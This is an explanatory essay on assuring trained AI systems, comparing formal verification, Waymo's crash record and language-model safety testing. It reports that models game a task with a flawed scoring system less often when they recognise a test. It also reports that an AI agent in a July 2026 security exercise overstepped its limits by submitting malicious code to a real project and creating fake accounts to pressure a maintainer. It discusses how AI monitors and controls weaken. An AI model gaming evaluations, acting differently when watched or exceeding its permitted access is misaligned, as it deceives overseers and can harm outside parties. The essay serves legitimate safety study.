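In the discussion under Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who has written with Tegmark on provably safe AI, proposed extending machine-checked proof to physical structures. He wrote that engineers have precise rules for safe bridges and could encode them in Lean. The claim that a design follows the rules would then be a theorem, and anyone could check its proof without trusting the designer.

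A commenter replied that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. The commenter expected that someone who wanted it to collapse could easily find a design that met every rule and still had a fatal flaw. On this view, the success of well-meaning engineers is very little evidence that the same rules would restrain a hostile AI.

The bridges described earlier give some support to both. Lean could certainly check Barker's girder. A design with a missing calculation could also be denied a certificate, which might have saved the Minneapolis bridge. Vose's county commissioners would have had their "honest arithmetic" without having to trust the engineer. But the rules behind the Tacoma Narrows Bridge covered only steady wind, so someone who knew its deck was unsafe could have chosen it to cause a disaster and still received a valid certificate.

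Omohundro replied that he had defended only the limited claim that formal methods could at least reproduce what engineers achieve now. He added that a certificate anyone can check has social value, because people no longer need to rely on an expert who may be incompetent or corrupt. He agreed that current practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, so he wants proofs that cover every attack available to a specified class of adversary.

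Omohundro's limited claim is sound, at least for design rules precise enough to encode. His answer about adversaries is weaker, because someone has to specify the class of attacks, and the theorem won't cover an attack nobody thought of, just as a reactor's event tree can omit floods. He also wrote that if a system is safe, a proof of its safety exists, and cited Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that anything true in every model of a set of axioms follows from the axioms. But a bridge may be safe for a reason the axioms omit, or unsafe despite a proof because one of the axioms is false. He says that engineers get their models from "inference from fundamental physics and experimental tests", so a Lean certificate for a bridge would still rest partly on tests.

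Another commenter in the discussion drew a distinction that matters more for AI, between proving that a program keeps to its specification whatever anyone sends it, as the seL4 team did, and proving that it will never harm anything else. The second proof would need a description of every system the program might affect, because a series of harmless-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the other side of the world. seL4's theorem protects the kernel from other programs, so it doesn't provide the protection that people who fear advanced AI want for the rest of the world.

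### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that tests software with random inputs and has about a million users. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but gives three reasons for thinking some researchers promise too much for it.

He first points out that a neural network with even a few billion weights is far too large for present tools to prove anything useful about. Treating its rounded numbers as exact would make the problem easier, but the conclusions might not apply to the real network. Omohundro concedes that proofs about the weights of large language models are probably impractical. He proposes putting a verified "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world to block any action that comes without a proof that it meets the safety rules. The gatekeeper could be a small designed program like seL4, so the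 proposal answers the objection about size, but it doesn't settle who writes the rules or whether they are good enough.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that proving an AI safe relative to a model of the world, as the Guaranteed Safe AI group proposes, only moves the problem, because someone has to show that the model is accurate. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro for DNA-making machines with safety proofs, which he says would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they never meant the machine to work out which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine makes nothing else. That version is far more realistic, but the proof would not cover the board's mistakes.

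Hatfield-Dodds's last objection is to proposals to have AI write verified tools instead of deploying powerful AI itself. Tegmark hopes that future networks will be able to turn most of what they have learned into verified programs, and conjectures that this share will grow as they become more intelligent. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes such programs but expects machine learning to remain better at the tasks it does best, so companies would still have a reason to deploy the networks. Recognising a pedestrian is a plausible example, since nobody has formally specified what a pedestrian looks like. He also notes that a tool that answers "what should I do next?" becomes an agent as soon as someone runs it in a loop that automatically carries out its answers.

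Omohundro replies more broadly that any complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because a powerful AI will find its flaws. The 144 defects in seL4, in code already in use, make this plausible for ordinary software. AES has survived without such a proof, but most software that an AI might attack is far more complex than AES and closer in size to Linux.

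## Robotaxis and language models: trained systems under the same tests

People use driverless cars and language models every day, although the makers of these systems have no proof like seL4's. The makers of bridges and airliners didn't have one either, and relied on margins, tests, stable designs and long records of use. There is a good deal of that evidence for driverless cars and much less for language models.

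### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in American cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, about 183 instead of about 1,024. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

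Companies must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) every driverless-car crash in which anyone claims an injury or an airbag goes off, so Waymo cannot choose which crashes to count. Its analysts calculate the figure for human drivers from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most. They then raise the injury rate for human drivers by nearly half, because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

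This last step favours Waymo slightly. Without it, the expected number of human crashes falls to about 700 and the reduction falls to 74 per cent. The comparison for crashes that set off an airbag does not use this correction, and it also gives a reduction of 82 per cent.

The benchmark matters more in comparisons between cities. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in Los Angeles and San Francisco, at 0.86 and 0.67 per million miles. These rates are 65 per cent below the human benchmark in Los Angeles and 90 per cent below it in San Francisco, mainly because the human rate is more than two and a half times as high in San Francisco. The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the comparison does not show that the cars drive better than an alert, sober person. None of the cities gets much snow, so the comparison includes little driving in it.

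Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently checked an earlier part of Waymo's record. They went through the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and found 64 crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, in about 50 million driverless miles. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), that is 68 per cent fewer than human drivers had, with 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The researchers could not check the records of Waymo's competitors in the same way because those companies do not publish their mileage.

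### What the mileage says about deaths

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far driverless cars must travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet must cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years.

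Waymo has now driven almost that far, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the statistics for human drivers count such deaths too. One death raises the distance required from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis on city streets, since it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo says it has not driven enough to publish a meaningful comparison for deaths alone.

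There is better evidence on serious crashes than on deaths alone. Waymo's figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even allowing for chance, the true reduction is probably at least 85 per cent. If deaths make up the usual share of serious crashes, Waymo's cars cause far fewer deaths than human drivers do. But a trained system may not fail the way people do. It might avoid nearly all ordinary collisions and still, very rarely, drive at full speed into something it has failed to recognise.

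Bloomfield and Rushby think beating human drivers will not be enough. They say it is widely accepted that driverless cars must be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, and quote the then head of Volkswagen, who thought even a tenth of Germany's present road deaths would be a disaster. Human drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles. To confirm a rate a hundred times lower, a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles without a fatal accident. At five million miles a week, for example, that would take 115 years.

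So far the public has been less demanding than that. People already ride in cars with a proven five- or sixfold reduction in injuries, but one bad accident may change their minds. Waymo's rival Cruise lost its licence in San Francisco after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path, though Bloomfield and Rushby note that the company's poor initial response probably contributed.

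### Closed lanes and school buses

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and one had tried to get past police holding back traffic. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department called the company's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped all freeway driving, for the second time that year.

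Waymo also issued two recalls, which it carries out by changing the software in its own fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced the recall. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had obeyed the officer's signals, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished that update two weeks before announcing the recall, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

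The freeway incidents don't affect the 82 per cent figure, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them and the comparison excludes freeways. A crash rate describes only the roads and conditions in which the cars have driven, so a company needs other evidence before it moves to a new kind of road. The bridge records had a similar gap, since a century of traffic over a bridge is little evidence of how it would withstand a flood it has not yet faced.

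The incidents also suggest that Waymo does not always succeed in fixing a known fault. It had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Late in 2025 it updated its software to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now investigating because most known violations happened after the update. An engineer who finds a misplaced comparison in a conventional program can correct that line and see why the correction works, but engineers who retrain a network have to test whether it has learned the intended behavior and still does everything else as well as before.

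Every update also makes past performance a weaker guide to future performance. Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions because separating them by version would leave too few for each. This is acceptable if the versions are similar, which is Downer's condition of design stability, but the total mileage is not evidence that they are.

A new version can build its own record quickly, at least for common accidents. In ten million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and Waymo's cars, at their usual rate, about seven. A new version that was no better than a human driver would therefore stand out within weeks. Ten million miles are too few to judge serious injuries, because even a record with none would be consistent with a rate of 0.3 per million miles, which is worse than the human rate of 0.21.

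Waymo releases software without waiting for that record. It compares each candidate version with a set of acceptance criteria and relies on a safety case that no unreasonable risk remains. The crash statistics show whether this process has worked so far.

When a driverless car fails, the harm is limited to the people in the crash. The company can stop the whole fleet within hours, as it did on freeways. But thousands of cars run the same software, so a bad update would give them all the same fault at once, which does not happen with human drivers.

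### A billion messages

Language models have a far larger record of use. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. Under the 3/*n* rule, if a particular failure does not occur in three billion messages, its rate is below one in a billion. ChatGPT's users send three billion messages in little more than a day.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The rule works only if someone notices the failures, and nobody checks most answers. A crashed car is obvious, but a wrong dose or a subtle security flaw in code may go unnoticed for years. Most of the messages are also nothing like the situations that worry people. A billion requests for recipes and cover letters are poor evidence of what a model will do when it works alone for two days with access to a company's servers.

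The designs also change quickly. An airliner's manufacturer may keep the same fuselage for fifty years, but AI companies replace their leading models within months, and nobody has a theory of which properties the next model will inherit. On 11 November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) retracted a generalisation about how AI models behave in tests. The generalisation had been accurate for earlier models, but a new model had made it obsolete after four days.

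Language models also have no equivalent of load and strength. Engineers can give a driverless car something like a safety factor. At 30 miles an hour, a car that brakes at 20 feet per second squared stops in about 48 feet, so if it always leaves 96 feet it has a factor of two, at least for obstacles it has detected. Developers of language models can measure how often a model misbehaves in a set of scenarios, and the rate might be 3 per cent. But they have no common scale for saying that one scenario is twice as severe as another, so nobody can test a model at one and a half times the worst pressure it will meet in service, as Airbus did with the A380's wing.

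### Tests that the model recognises

A test is useful only if the specimen behaves as it would in service. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests many leading models before release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its makers intend.)

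Considering that it might be in a test need not change what a model does, but sometimes it seems to. Anthropic's investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its output, and in 43 per cent of their audit transcripts they found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. The figure for the previous version, Mythos 5.1, was 35 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for barely estimating how much this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

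peralice measured the effect in one case. The experiment used a task with a tempting way to cheat, and Claude Fable 5.2, a sibling of Mythos 5.2, took it in 34 per cent of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. For the earlier Fable 5.1 the same line made almost no difference (57 per cent against 53). This was a couple of days' work, which peralice calls very tentative, and on another task with a flawed scoring system Fable 5.2 cheated anyway.

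Even so, a test could be very misleading. Suppose a model cheats 34 per cent of the time when it doesn't identify a task as a test and 7 per cent when it does, and that it identifies nine tests in ten. Evaluators will then measure a rate of 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 34, or about 10 per cent. Users will see more than three times as much cheating. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators more confident in their figure but wouldn't correct it.

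The Comet's fatigue test was also misleading, but once investigators understood why, engineers could test a fresh cabin. Evaluators of language models have no remedy that simple. They can make tests more realistic, but newer models are better at distinguishing tests from real use. They can also try to suppress the internal activity that indicates a model has detected a test, but they are then testing an altered model.

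Misbehaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspects it is being watched. A model that attacks someone in such a test will do so in at least some circumstances. Good behaviour is weaker evidence, because a reliable model and one that behaves well only under observation would both show it.

### The July 2026 incident

Several times in 2026, AI agents taking part in security tests entered real computer systems outside the test. In one case, AISI had set Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards turned off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these runs, it submitted malicious code to a real software project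 and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no harm resulted.

AISI published an incident report in August and a longer investigation in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation and ran it repeatedly, much as the Comet's investigators pumped water into a surviving cabin. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think nothing is real.

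This resembles aviation's practice of studying failures and publishing the results, but it has two weaknesses. AISI was investigating a test it had run, and Anthropic a model it had built, whereas air-accident investigators work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer. The cause is also less definite. The Comet's investigators could point to the corner of a hatch, which de Havilland could redesign. AISI's researchers could describe a habit of reasoning and measure how often it appeared, but they could not identify a part to replace. AISI (2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often in the same exercise, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested, so the improvement may be partly an effect of the test.

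### What the safety cases contain

Developers of the most capable models now publish a long document, usually called a system card, with each release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a typical one. The card covers what the model could contribute to biological attacks, hacking and automated AI research, how well its safeguards work, and whether hidden instructions in a web page can take control of it. It also includes a report from the independent evaluator METR and an assessment of the risk from the model's own misbehaviour.

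A safety case has to turn such findings into an argument. Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, in *Safety Cases* (2024), distinguish four arguments that a developer could make:

- the model is unable to cause a catastrophe;
- outside controls would stop it if it tried;
- it is trustworthy, so it would not try although it could;
- other AI systems, which people have reason to trust, judge it safe.

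Inability is the easiest of these arguments to support with tests, since a model that fails a hacking exercise after a serious effort to help it succeed probably cannot carry out a real attack. This argument is becoming harder to make as models improve. Without it, developers have to rely on controls or on the model's trustworthiness, and a claim of trustworthiness depends heavily on behavioural tests, which models increasingly recognise as tests.

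Mowshowitz describes the assessment of misbehaviour as a "delta" because it sets out what has changed since the previous assessment. Aircraft regulators reason the same way when they approve a new version of an old airliner. This went wrong with the 737 MAX, where the change was larger than it looked. The comparison is harder for language models because the developer cannot list the behavioural differences between two sets of weights.

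### Proofs about neural networks

Engineers can prove things about a trained network if it is small enough. One such network has a single input, *x*, between 0.9 and 1.1. Its middle unit computes 2*x* − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero, which gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2. The network then multiplies that value by three and subtracts one, giving an output between 1.4 and 2.6. The output is therefore positive for every input in the range, including the infinitely many that nobody will test.

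In larger networks, the calculated ranges become too wide. Suppose *x* can vary by up to 0.2, two units both pass it on unchanged, and the output subtracts one from the other, so it is always zero. A program that tracks only the range of each unit will calculate an output range of −0.2 to 0.2, because it doesn't account for the two units always being equal. Over many layers, such errors accumulate until the range is useless. The program can avoid them by analyzing each combination of on and off units separately, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

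In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues found a way to rule out most combinations without examining them. They applied it to experimental networks for avoiding collisions between drones, each with 300 units and five inputs, including distance and speed. They proved, for example, that one network always advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. Later tools have handled image classifiers with more than 100 million weights, but they prove much narrower properties, typically that very small changes to one particular picture will not change its label.

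The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights. Their size is one obstacle to proof, and another is that someone must write down what to prove. A rule such as "Turn right if an aircraft approaches from the left" is easy to state in terms of five numbers, but nobody has a mathematical definition of a reply that doesn't help anyone commit fraud.

### How far the impossibility results reach

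*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues mathematically that the obstacle to verification is more fundamental than size. It concludes that verifiably safe general AI is a contradiction in terms, or close to one, rather than a distant engineering target.

The argument starts from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program will ever delete a certain file. If a final instruction to delete the file is added to a program that never touches it, the new program deletes the file exactly when the original finishes. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any such program finishes, but Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no general method can do this. Rice showed that no general method can answer any non-trivial question about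 what programs compute.

This rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program, but a proof about one program is still possible, and the seL4 team produced one. Engineers can also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and refuse to run anything it cannot approve. They will reject some safe programs, which is inconvenient but does not reduce safety. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the work may be impossibly long. It certainly would be for a language model, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different thousand-word prompts.

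The more original part of the argument concerns AI that rewrites itself. A safety certificate for today's version does not cover tomorrow's, and no algorithm can predict, for every such system, whether its next change will preserve safety. Adding a second AI as supervisor raises the same problem for the supervisor. But designers could block any change that doesn't come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita counts this as giving up generality, which is true by the paper's definition, because the system can no longer change in every way it might. The theorem shows that developers must restrict self-modification if they want lasting certificates, but an AI that has to forgo some improvements could still be extremely capable.

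### The security mindset

People who accept all of this still disagree about how much assurance a trained system needs. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (Yudkowsky, 2017) compares two ways of protecting a file of passwords. An ordinarily paranoid engineer imagines a thief stealing the file, and encrypts it. An engineer with a *security mindset* asks why the file needs to contain the passwords, and stores only scrambled versions from which nobody can recover them. The second design does not depend on the engineer having imagined every way a thief might get in.

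Yudkowsky wants AI developers to think like the second engineer. Training away each bad behaviour as it appears is ordinary paranoia, and he expects it to fail against an intelligence that can find routes its makers never considered.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that training a network is unlike computer security. A network in training has no adversary searching for its flaws unless somebody supplies one, and an AI with roughly the right values has no reason to look for gaps in them. Machine learning also tolerates changes that would ruin a conventional program. For example, averaging the weights of two related networks often produces a better one.

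Waymo's record is good evidence for Quintin Pope's side. Most of what a robotaxi meets on the road is not trying to defeat it, and its makers have greatly improved on human drivers by finding and correcting faults, without anything Yudkowsky would call deep security. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence for Yudkowsky's side. No outsider was attacking those agents, but they were good at finding ways to reach their goal, including some that got past restrictions their makers had expected to hold. Training agents to succeed at difficult tasks can evidently produce the kind of search that Pope thought would be absent by default. This does not show that the agents had hostile values, and they would have lost only points in an exercise by stopping short of the attack.

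Bloomfield and Rushby's position doesn't depend on who is right about the agents. They propose surrounding the trained part with simpler systems, or guards, an approach they call the *dependability* view. They contrast this with the *trustworthiness* view, in which engineers claim some assurance for the trained part itself, and they expect real systems to need a mixture. They also warn that without a thorough understanding of the trained part, engineers may be unable to use a short test to justify a much longer period of use, as they can with a well-analysed aircraft system.

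The difficulty for driverless cars is perception. A simple, well-understood program can calculate the braking distance and apply the brakes in time, but it needs the positions of the other vehicles, and only trained networks can interpret the camera images well enough to provide them. Engineers can use several networks and different kinds of sensor, then add simpler safety checks as a backup. Each layer helps to the extent that it fails on different occasions from the others, so the common-cause problem applies here too.

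The same difficulty is worse for guards on language models, because judging whether a message is harmful requires understanding language. AISI says companies typically use one leading AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. Two models trained on much the same text may share blind spots. AISI also finds that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

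Some safeguards work without anyone understanding the model. A computer with no internet connection cannot attack a stranger's software project, whatever commands the model on it issues. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This is the purest form of the dependability view, but cutting off access is more practical in a laboratory than in a workplace. A model that repairs code on a company's servers needs a connection to them, so the company needs a way to control which of the model's commands get through.
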